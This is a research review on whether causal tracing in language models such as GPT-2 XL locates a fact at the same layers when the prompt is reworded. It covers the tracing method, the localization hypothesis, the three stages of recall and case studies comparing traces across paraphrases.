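# Does causal tracing find the same layers when a fact is reworded?

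## How causal tracing assigns a fact to a layer

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through the variables in between. They scrambled the numbers that represent a name in the model, restored one internal state at a time to its original value, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. On average, it recovered most when they restored states in the middle layers at the last token of the name. Methods for editing single facts in a trained model used this result to choose which layers to change. However, each trace starts from one sentence, and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

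### Tokens, layers and prompts

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. GPT-2 XL, the model in the original experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, also known as a hidden state, then each layer adds two contributions to it:

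$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The attention contribution $a$ brings in information from other tokens. The MLP contribution $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) describes it as the model's main pathway, which every module reads from and writes to. In autoregressive models, which produce text from left to right, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. The model turns the final vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

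An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret this as a memory, in which the first matrix and the nonlinear function form a key and the second matrix retrieves a value. Benz and colleagues distinguish two versions of this interpretation. In the per-neuron version, each unit in the middle of the MLP has its own key and value, so a handful of units could hold a fact. Meng and colleagues adopt the per-layer version, in which the key is the whole pattern of activity across the units and no single unit has to correspond to anything.

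Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The model receives only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which names the subject, expresses the relation and stops just before the object. Causal tracing measures what happens on that prompt, so any claim about the fact itself is an inference from that measurement.

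### Three runs on one prompt

Meng and colleagues run the model on the Space Needle prompt under three conditions. In the clean run, the model gets the unaltered prompt and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the model still has the relation but loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The restored run starts with the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one chosen token and layer with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

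Let $o$ be the correct object, $P$ its probability in the clean run and $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the damage that the noise does, and the indirect effect is the part of the damage that one clean state undoes:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and they repeat each measurement with ten different draws. If the noise is much weaker, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is too small for the method to work.

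*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace for a slightly different prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect (TE) is 0.922. A restoration that brought the probability back to 0.461 would have an indirect effect (IE) of 0.460, about half the total. Because the total effect varies so much between prompts, Hase and colleagues report this fraction, IE divided by TE, instead of the raw difference.

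A large indirect effect shows that restoring one clean state is enough to recover the answer in an otherwise damaged network, but not that the undamaged model depends on that state. A hidden state also contains the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so a peak among hidden states marks a place where the information is already present, though an earlier layer may have supplied it. To help locate that layer, Meng and colleagues also restore the MLP or attention contribution alone.

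### From a grid to one layer

Restoring the MLP contribution of a single layer had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten adjacent layers together, from four below the chosen layer to five above it, and plotted the result at the chosen layer. An MLP effect "at layer 17" therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22. The experimenter chooses the size of this window (Hase and colleagues use five layers by default). The window is cut short near either end of the network, which can shift a peak.

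For a prompt of T tokens in a model of L layers, causal tracing yields a T × L grid of effects. To compare prompts, researchers reduce the grid to a trace curve with one number per layer, either the effect at the last subject token or the largest effect at any token. The traced layer is the layer where this curve is highest. Benz and colleagues include this method in a graphical tool for exploring edits. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" on GPT-2 XL, their traced layer is 7, while the editing software behind the tool uses layer 17 by default.

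Both steps lose information. Taking the maximum over tokens can combine effects at different words into one curve, and choosing a single highest layer treats a sharp spike and a broad plateau alike. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They called a trace concentrated if at most three layers besides the highest one reached half the maximum effect. Only 74 of the 652 traces met this definition. The rest were broader, partly because neighbouring five-layer windows share four of their layers. The highest layer also varied widely between facts. For many it fell outside layers 4 to 9, the range that popular editing methods change in GPT-J, with some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

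### The average trace in GPT-2 XL

The claim that facts have a typical location rests on averages. Meng and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of facts and false alternatives they had compiled for testing edits, using only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

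Two areas of the averaged grid stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which was expected because the model predicts its answer from that position. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single clean hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, Hase and colleagues from 1.) When Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention modules separately at this token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17, while attention reached only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

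Recovery varies considerably between prompts, which the averages don't show. Mean recovery at the last subject token is 8.7 points at layer 15, but about 11 points when the best layer is picked separately for each prompt. Part of the difference must come from picking the largest of 48 noisy measurements, and the rest comes from prompts that peak at other layers. The decisive token also varies. It was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", where "Electric" contributed little.

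To test whether the MLPs at the subject token contribute to the answer, Meng and colleagues ran a severing test. They restored a clean hidden state as before, but held all MLP contributions at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so that the clean state could not influence them. Restored states in the lower layers then lost their effect on the answer, while those in the higher layers kept most of theirs. Clean states in the lower layers therefore seem to need processing by the middle MLPs before they can affect the answer, whereas states above those MLPs already contain what they add. Severing attention in the same way produced no such transition. This test is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than the height of the peak alone, because it separates the layers where information is present from the layers that process it.

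### The hypothesis and how much movement it allows

Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis based on these results. It holds that each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector encoding the subject and outputs a vector encoding memorized properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate across the middle layers, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. According to the hypothesis, factual recall is therefore localized to a type of module, a range of layers and a position in the text.

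They also proposed that this picture is complete, so that the choice and arrangement of layers within the middle range does not matter further, and conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They cited as support a 2021 study of the BERT model by Zhao and colleagues, which they read as showing that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for nearly the opposite point, that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Their own experiments still led them to a similar idea, that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to do so.

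A traced layer that moves from 14 to 20 when someone rewords the prompt is therefore compatible with the hypothesis. The conjecture is about where in the weights a fact could have been stored, and the weights do not change between prompts. Apart from measurement error, a fact stored entirely in one layer should trace to roughly that layer under every wording. Movement fits better with the accumulation part of the hypothesis, in which several middle layers each supply part of the answer, because a new wording may change how much each layer supplies. A peak at a different token or in the final layers would be harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, but it is hard to say how much harder because the hypothesis sets no numerical limits on the middle range.

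Later work supports accumulation more clearly than storage in any one layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, they looked for a set of layers that was enough to prepare the subject's vectors for the answer, but would not be enough if any layer were removed. The layers outside the set received states from a prompt about a different subject. The vectors were ready early, on average by layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, but the great majority of facts needed more than one layer to prepare them. The sets had gaps between layers in 33% of cases for LLaMA and 79% for Qwen.

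When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different set of layers that also worked for about 80% of the prompts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. So different layers can, in a sense, do the same job, as the conjecture holds, but they do it in groups. It is unknown whether the models ever use the deeper groups in normal operation, because the experiment forces the computation onto them.

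### The average site in newer models

Most models traced since 2022 show the same early site at the subject, though its depth varies. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of how edits alter a model's internal features, repeats the averaged traces and the severing test on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. It finds the largest gap between severing MLPs and severing attention at layers 3 to 10.

The evidence is least settled for the Qwen family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly completed facts for each. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar pattern. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring attention in the early layers at the last subject token also had a large effect, and in some of them a larger one than restoring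 the MLPs. The severing test gave a different result. The table shows how much the average indirect effect fell when Choe and colleagues severed each module in the layers where its effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

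Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to information that can flow around a blocked attention layer, and they put more trust in a third test. They set a module's output to zero across five consecutive layers and count how many of the model's top 50 predictions still relate to the subject. In the Qwen-type models, that count dropped substantially when they blocked early attention. But the count reflects general knowledge about the subject, not recall of one particular fact, and early attention may simply be assembling a name that spans several tokens. The results therefore show that attention matters early in these models, but not that it stores the facts.

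Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of restoring a state, gives similarly mixed results. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both early MLPs and early attention at the subject tokens mattered in every language model tested. The same experiments included models that accept images. In the LLaVA-type models, this early effect was missing when the subject was presented as a picture, although it was present in the language models they were built on.

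Masked diffusion models are a stronger test of generality because they learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text and their attention runs in both directions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with autoregressive models of matching size and depth. Park and Jo measured the probability of the answer at the first masked position after the prompt. Both diffusion models had the early site, in early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Their peaks were weaker and more diffuse than those of the matched autoregressive models, even on facts where the two models were equally confident. A flatter peak makes the traced layer less certain for an individual prompt, regardless of the average across prompts.

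The available traces of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, come from Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026). In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, they added noise to the subject as usual but restored states only at the final token of the prompt. They also measured the model's preference for the true object over one false alternative, not the probability of the true object. The best layer on the first 128 prompts was layer 44 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, and layer 19 in Mixtral, which has 32. These results are not comparable with layer 15 in GPT-2 XL, because the experiment did not test the early site. The best layer can also change with the sample. On a second set of 128 prompts, layer 21 of Mixtral did slightly better than layer 19.

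### Three meanings of "the same site"

Two prompts can share a site in three senses, which call for different evidence.

The traces for a fact and its rewording may both peak in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, though perhaps several layers apart. The hypothesis of Meng and colleagues predicts this kind of agreement, and the averages across architectures can't show whether the peaks match more closely.

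Two wordings of a fact may share a single layer, meaning that their trace curves peak at the same layer. An editing method that changes one weight matrix needs a single layer to target. Averages across prompts cannot show whether two wordings share a peak, and broad plateaus, overlapping windows and random noise complicate comparisons of individual prompts.

Two wordings of a fact may also share neurons, meaning that the same MLP units contribute to the answer under both. Causal tracing could identify layer 17 for both wordings even if they rely on different units within it. Causal tracing as described here cannot detect this difference because it restores whole vectors. The evidence on neurons comes from attribution methods, which score each unit by its contribution to the answer. The highest-scoring units are called knowledge neurons.

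## What rewording a prompt can change inside the model

Rewording a prompt changes the states that the model computes from the text, but not the model's weights. In an autoregressive model, each token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two wordings that begin the same way have identical states up to the first token that differs. How much they share depends on where the subject's name appears.

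### Prompts that match up to the end of the subject

The embedding of a token depends only on the token and its position. Each layer then computes a new state at token $i$ from the states at that token and the ones before it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = F^{(l)}\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Models use a mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. As Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the mask sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. The first layer's state at token $i$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The second layer's state at token $i$ combines only first-layer states from those tokens, so it too depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, and the same holds for every later layer.

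The prompts "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle is in the city of" are the same through the word "in". Any given autoregressive model therefore has identical clean states at every layer for those shared tokens, including the last subject token, "Needle". If the experimenter adds the same noise to the subject in both prompts, the corrupted states for those tokens are identical too. Restoring a clean state at "Needle" then replaces the same corrupted vector with the same clean vector in both prompts.

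Let $V^{(l)}$ stand for all the states up to the last subject token after a restoration at layer $l$, and $V^{*}$ for the same states without one. Let $g_w$ be the rest of the computation under wording $w$, which turns those states into a probability for the right answer. The indirect effect is then

$$\mathrm{IE}_w(l) = g_w\left(V^{(l)}\right) - g_w\left(V^{*}\right)$$

Only $g$ depends on the wording, so any difference between the two trace curves must arise at the later tokens. If those tokens respond half as strongly to every restoration, the curve shrinks but the traced layer stays the same. The traced layer moves only if the new ending changes which restorations have the largest effect. This could happen through timing. For example, a restoration at layer 20 comes too late for attention that read the subject's state at layer 15, so an ending that reads the subject at earlier layers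 should favour lower layers. The same argument applies to restoring a window of MLP layers. The MLPs at the subject compute the same thing in both clean runs, even if the traces differ.

All this assumes that the experimenter uses the same noise for every wording. If they draw new noise for each wording, the noise alone will make the corrupted states differ.

The argument fails for bidirectional models, in which every token can attend to every other. Park and Jo point out that in masked diffusion models even the blank slots appended for the answer can influence the state at the last subject token, so they keep the slots in place when they compute an edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces facts in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B by masking tokens instead of adding noise, and finds that attention in the first layer assembles the state that the early MLPs then process.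 In such a model, relation words after the subject could enter that state from the start. Traces for two wordings may still peak in the same place, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that the wordings share any state.

### Three stages of recall

Knowing what the model computes at each token helps predict what a rewording will change. Geva and colleagues propose that recall has three stages. They studied 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completes correctly.

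In the first stage, enrichment, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the state at its last token. Geva and colleagues converted that state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while doing this to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

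In the second stage, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. In the third stage, attention uses this information to extract the answer from the enriched subject. To find the order of these steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to chosen words across several adjacent layers. Blocking the relation words reduced the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject at higher layers reduced it by up to 60%.

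The extraction step does real selection. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state just before attention moved it to first place. One enriched state can thus contain many facts about a subject, and could in principle serve many wordings. (These rankings are approximate, especially in early layers, because they apply the model's output step to states that it normally processes further.)

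Newer models show the same order. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied states between prompts in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Copying the final token's state from a prompt about a different relation began to switch the output reliably at layers 6 to 16, depending on the model, while copying it from a prompt about a different subject did so only at layers 18 to 32. Information about the subject was present much earlier at the subject's own token, where copying the state in the early layers switched the output in 90% to 100% of cases. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the three stages as the standard picture, but adds that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. Qwen models are a partial exception because of the role that Choe and colleagues found for early attention in them.

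The table applies this account to four rewordings of "Gazi University is headquartered in", whose answer is Ankara. It treats each word as one token for simplicity.

| Change | New prompt | First word whose state changes | Stages most directly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New relation words after the subject | Gazi University has its headquarters in | has | Relation, extraction |
| New text before the subject | As it happens, Gazi University is headquartered in | As | Enrichment |
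| Relation before the subject | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | The | Enrichment, relation |
| Another name for the subject | Gazi Üniversitesi is headquartered in | Üniversitesi | Enrichment |

Real paraphrases often change words both before and after the subject. In the CounterFact record for this fact, which Meng and colleagues print in full, the main prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and one paraphrase is "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in". The paraphrase adds "located" after the subject, but it also drops the "s" from "headquarters" before the subject, which is enough to change every state from that word on.

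### New relation words after the subject

Here enrichment is identical by construction, so only the processing of later tokens can differ. The most relevant evidence concerns attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, each of which weights earlier tokens separately. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) replaced the relation words after the subject with those of another relation, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This changed which heads attended from the last token of the prompt to the last subject token. They then removed the contributions that the most relation-sensitive 10% of heads carried between those two tokens. The model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 12% when they removed similarly large contributions from randomly chosen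 heads.

Relation words can therefore change how the model uses a subject's state. If the model uses heads in different layers for two wordings, their traces could peak in different places. However, changing the relation changes the correct object, whereas a paraphrase keeps the same object, so the model may well use the same heads. Niwa and colleagues did not compare paraphrases.

Changing the relation words can also change the size of the effects in a trace. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so the relation words can still favour some answers in the corrupted run. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that promote answers that suit the relation regardless of the subject. In one trace by Meng and colleagues, no group of MLP layers within the subject's name had a decisive effect, and GPT-2 XL seemed to predict the piano as the subject's instrument based on the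 word "performing" in the prompt. When the wording alone makes the correct answer more likely, restoring a subject state has less of the answer's probability to recover. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect partly corrects for this, but not when the total effect is close to zero.

### New text before the subject

Adding text before the subject shifts the subject's position and lets its tokens attend to the new words. This may change both the clean and corrupted states, as well as the layers where enrichment takes place. To allow for these changes, Meng and colleagues averaged the subject's representation over random prefixes in ROME, their method for editing one fact through a small change to one MLP weight matrix.

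Rewording a prompt can change the model's internal state in a specific way that affects the answer. Niwa and colleagues used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. They copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with a different year. In all four models, this raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's answer, and left the scores of other years' answers largely unchanged. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. It was largely specific to the subject, since an average shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of it.

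The year also affected the answer without going through the subject, because the last token attended directly to the year from the middle layers onward. In a trace, adding noise to the subject would not block that route. Useful context before the subject could therefore lower the peak at the last subject token, even if the subject's state contained the same information. Unlike a paraphrase, however, a year changes the right answer. These experiments show that earlier words can alter the subject's state, but they don't show that an opening phrase that doesn't change the right answer would alter it enough to change the result of a trace.

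Models can process a subject differently when it comes at the very start of the prompt. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the MLP activations of first tokens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were very different from those of later tokens. Putting random text in front of one-word subjects removed the difference. A likely reason for the difference is that the first token can attend only to itself. T5's encoder, where every token can also attend to later ones, showed no such difference. Position embeddings explained only part of it. Llama models avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special start token before the text.

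In GPT-2 XL, adding "As it happens," before a one-word subject may drastically change the subject's state just by moving it out of the first position. Comparisons of wordings in these older models should keep the subject out of the first position in both prompts. Otherwise, a difference between the traces may reflect only this change in position.

### The relation before the subject

In "The mother tongue of X is", the relation comes before the name, so the last subject token can attend to "mother tongue" and enrichment could favour languages from the start. In "X is a native speaker of", the last subject token has no information about the relation, and its state has to suit questions about X's birthplace or profession equally well. The relation-first wording also leaves only one token after the subject, so the later stages have little text in which to differ.

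This makes a shift in the trace plausible, but it doesn't tell us the direction. The peak might grow taller if the subject's state already leans towards the right kind of answer. It might move to lower layers if the last token can extract the answer sooner, or stay at the same layers if enrichment adds the same general information regardless of the question.

Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the subject came first. Information from the subject reached the last token at the same range of layers in both groups, which suggests that extraction happens in the same layers in either order. Blocking the relation words hurt the prediction more, and across more layers, when those words came first. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first position, because blocking attention to the first token usually hurts the prediction in these models, whatever the token is. When they left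 that token unblocked across the whole sample, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%.

*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence that the order of subject and relation affects the timing of the stages. With its main template, which names the subject first (for example, "Given X, the capital of this one is"), the relation's effect at the last token appears clearly before the subject's. With relation-first templates such as "Tell me that the capital of X is", the relation's effect still appears earlier, but the gap is less obvious. Both comparisons are of effects at the last token, so they don't show whether the early peak at the subject moves.

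### Another name for the subject

Giving the subject a new name changes the tokens to which the experimenter adds noise, so very little of the trace has to stay the same. "Gazi University" and "Gazi Üniversitesi" share their states at "Gazi" but differ at the last subject token, while "Muhammad Ali" and "Cassius Clay" share no tokens. The experimenter corrupts every token in the name, so a longer name also receives more noise, which can change the total effect.

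The model has to reach the same facts from different tokens, which mostly affects enrichment. If the new name is rare or split into many tokens, attention may need more layers to combine them before the MLPs can add useful information. The causal tracing peak could then appear in a later layer or at another token.

The last token of the subject usually matters most. Geva and colleagues blocked the prompt's last token from attending to all but one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if the last subject token was the one left unblocked, whereas blocking that token typically cut the answer's probability by 50% to 100%. But in some names an earlier token is decisive, as with "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". Comparing traces only at the last subject token can therefore make a shift to an earlier word look like a weaker trace. Later tests of edited facts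 also use alternative names, but they measure whether the edit carries over, not where the trace peaks.

### When a fact is available in only some wordings

Rewording a prompt can shift the trace, and it can also prevent the model from giving the answer even though the fact is in its weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, produced this failure under controlled conditions with fictional countries and capitals.

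Jang and colleagues trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, in two stages. In the first, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B.") and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and instructions. In the second, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The researchers then tested both copies on 300 of the new facts and averaged the results over eight training runs. The table gives the share of capitals that each copy produced correctly.

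| Prompt | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X is | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The last row is the list form, which appeared in neither stage of training. The copy trained on statements never answered it correctly, although it had learned the facts almost perfectly. The causal-attention argument narrows down the reason. "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:" are identical through the country's name, so the model computes the same states for the country in both. Replacing "is" with a colon nevertheless reduced accuracy from 0.995 to 0.024, so the failure must have happened after the subject.

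Jang and colleagues confirmed this by swapping states in the copy trained on statements. They replaced the state at the final token of the list prompt, just before the answer, with the corresponding state from the statement prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 0.997 to 0.023. Replacing the state at the last token of the country's name had no effect at any of the seven depths tested, all in the first third of the network. This is informative because the list prompt also changes the text before the country, so that state could have caused the errors.

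The replacement state did not have to come from a prompt about the same country. At layer 4, a state from a prompt about another country's capital gave an accuracy of 0.951, and one from a prompt about a currency gave 0.946. The state therefore seems to carry information about how to retrieve an answer rather than which answer to give. Part of the effect comes from the word "is" alone. A state from "The weather today is" restored accuracy to 0.734 at layer 4, but to only 0.018 at layer 6, where a state from a prompt about the same fact still reached 0.779.

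Putting an unrelated 30-token passage in front of the prompts made little difference. The copy trained on statements scored 1.000 on the statement form and still scored 0.000 on the list form. The words near the answer mattered much more. Across sixteen wordings, average accuracy rose from 0.02 when only the final word matched the training sentence to 0.97 when the last four words did.

These experiments did not include causal traces, but their results affect what tracing can measure. When a model gives the right answer almost no probability in the clean run, adding noise can barely lower it. The total effect is then close to zero, and tracing can't identify a meaningful layer for that wording. Studies that trace only correctly completed prompts therefore leave out the cases in which rewording has its largest effect.

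It is unclear how common such failures are for ordinary facts. Jang and colleagues used small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and trained them on each new fact about eleven times in a single sentence form. The failure was already milder in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 0.603 on the list form after training on statements alone. In that model, the reverse swap reduced accuracy from 0.999 to 0.550, not to nearly zero. The training data of large pretrained models usually includes well-known facts in many wordings, so these models are more like the copy trained on five forms.

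## Direct comparisons of traces across wordings

No large study has yet compared the layers that causal tracing finds for individual facts across paraphrases. The most direct evidence is a case study of six prompts about two landmarks. Another study compares differently worded questions about the current year, and two compare average traces across languages. One more traces prompts from a paraphrase collection but reports only averages.

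### Two landmarks in GPT-2 XL

Benz and colleagues used their editing tool to check whether causal tracing finds the same layer when a prompt is reworded. They wrote several prompts for the same fact, kept those that GPT-2 XL completed with the right city, and ran the tool's causal trace on each without editing the model. The table lists the six traces for which they report a layer.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
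|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

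All six layers fall between 12 and 20 in a model with 48, close to the peaks in Meng and colleagues' averages (layer 15 for hidden states and 17 for MLPs). Benz and colleagues report that other facts behaved similarly, but give no numbers. They conclude that the traces tended to converge on a similar region but did not reliably pick out one layer, and that the variability needs deeper study before anyone can draw firm conclusions. That seems fair. The region is stable enough for the localized factual association hypothesis, but someone who wanted to edit a single layer would get three different answers for the Eiffel Tower.

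Benz and colleagues do not state which kind of trace curve their layers come from, or at which token they read it, so it is unclear how far apart the layers really are. One prompt yields separate curves for hidden states, MLPs and attention, and Stanford NLP's tutorial notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)* plots all three for a Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL. With the ten-layer MLP windows that Meng and colleagues used, windows centred on layers 16 and 20 would share six layers, so a shift of four layers would be a smaller change than it looks. Windows centred on layers 12 and 20 would share only two. If the tool takes the largest effect at any token, some of the six peaks may not be at the subject.

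### What could have moved the Eiffel Tower trace

The two Eiffel Tower prompts that traced to layers 16 and 20 are identical through the word "Tower", so they share the same clean states for the subject. Therefore, a change in how the model processes the subject can't explain the shift. The cause must be the words after the subject, a peak at a different token, or noise that differed between the two runs.

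This pair also contains the most doubtful paraphrase. "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in Paris" implies that the tower is in Paris, but a building can be in Paris without being its most iconic structure. The prompt therefore has a slightly different meaning, and "France" or "Europe" would complete it as naturally as "Paris".

ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased sentence patterns from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), uses a stricter standard. Experts wrote and selected patterns that express the same relation for any subject, such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]". People then checked up to five paraphrases per relation against a base pattern, with 95.5% agreement. The "iconic structure" pattern would probably fail such a check, since it holds for very few subjects.

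Without that prompt, the Eiffel Tower still traces to different layers under different wordings (12 and 16), as does the Space Needle (14 and 18). But the prompts in these pairs differ before the subject as well as after it, so the subject's states may have changed. Only one comparison rules out a change in the subject's states, and in that comparison a change of meaning could explain the shift.

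The layer may also depend on how the prompt opens. The three prompts that begin with "The" followed by the subject traced to layers 16, 18 and 20, while the three with more text before the subject traced to 12, 14 and 14. Earlier context might help the model process the name in lower layers. But even if the opening made no difference, six distinct results would split this cleanly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The endings also change along with the openings, and the two prompts with identical subject states differ by four layers even though they have the same opening.

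The Space Needle prompts also test whether a shortcut in the wording affects the trace. Benz and colleagues used the model's intermediate states to rank its vocabulary and found "Seattle" among the top ten tokens as early as layer 3 for "is located in downtown" and layer 2 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". They suspect that the model links the word "downtown" directly to "Seattle". "Seattle" did not appear early in the wording that ends in "of", yet that prompt traced to layer 14, the same layer as one of the "downtown" prompts. The two "downtown" prompts traced to layers four apart, so the shortcut does not explain the differences in traced layer among these three prompts.

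### Asking for the current year

A second comparison uses more prompts but a less typical fact. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues studied which year language models treat as current. In their declarative task, which asks for the year directly, they traced OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four wordings: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". They used ten prompts for each wording, which differed only in the two worked examples placed in front to make the model answer with a year.

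The tracing method also differs from the one Meng and colleagues used. Van Adrichem and colleagues add no noise. They set the output of the attention or MLP modules to zero at one token across five consecutive layers, and measure how much this changes the model's preference for a year. Because the model splits a year into two tokens, they look at its first three digits, such as "202". If $t^\star$ is the most likely three-digit beginning before the intervention, then the preference $m$ and the size of the shift are

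$$m = p(t^\star) - \sum_{t \neq t^\star} p(t)$$

$$\mathrm{shift} = \left| m_{\mathrm{after}} - m_{\mathrm{before}} \right|$$

where the sum covers all other three-digit beginnings. A large shift means that the answer depends on the modules at that site, which a causal trace does not show.

The results were fairly consistent within each group of ten, where the examples before the question changed. When the question changed, from one group to another, the influential tokens and layers varied, and van Adrichem and colleagues found no pattern that held across the two formats or the two choices of keyword.

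The first token of the prompt was often the most influential position, even when it had nothing to do with time. Van Adrichem and colleagues attribute this to the special role of the first position, which also complicated the blocking experiments of Geva and colleagues. A peak at the first token is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the year.

The groups differ in more than wording. The examples for the two "current year" prompts give a month and a weekday. The examples for the two "date today" prompts are historical events with their dates, and these prompts include "June 14," before the model has to produce the year. The fairest comparison is between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", since both use the same months and weekdays. Even there, the conclusion comes from comparing the averaged maps by eye, without measuring how much they overlap.

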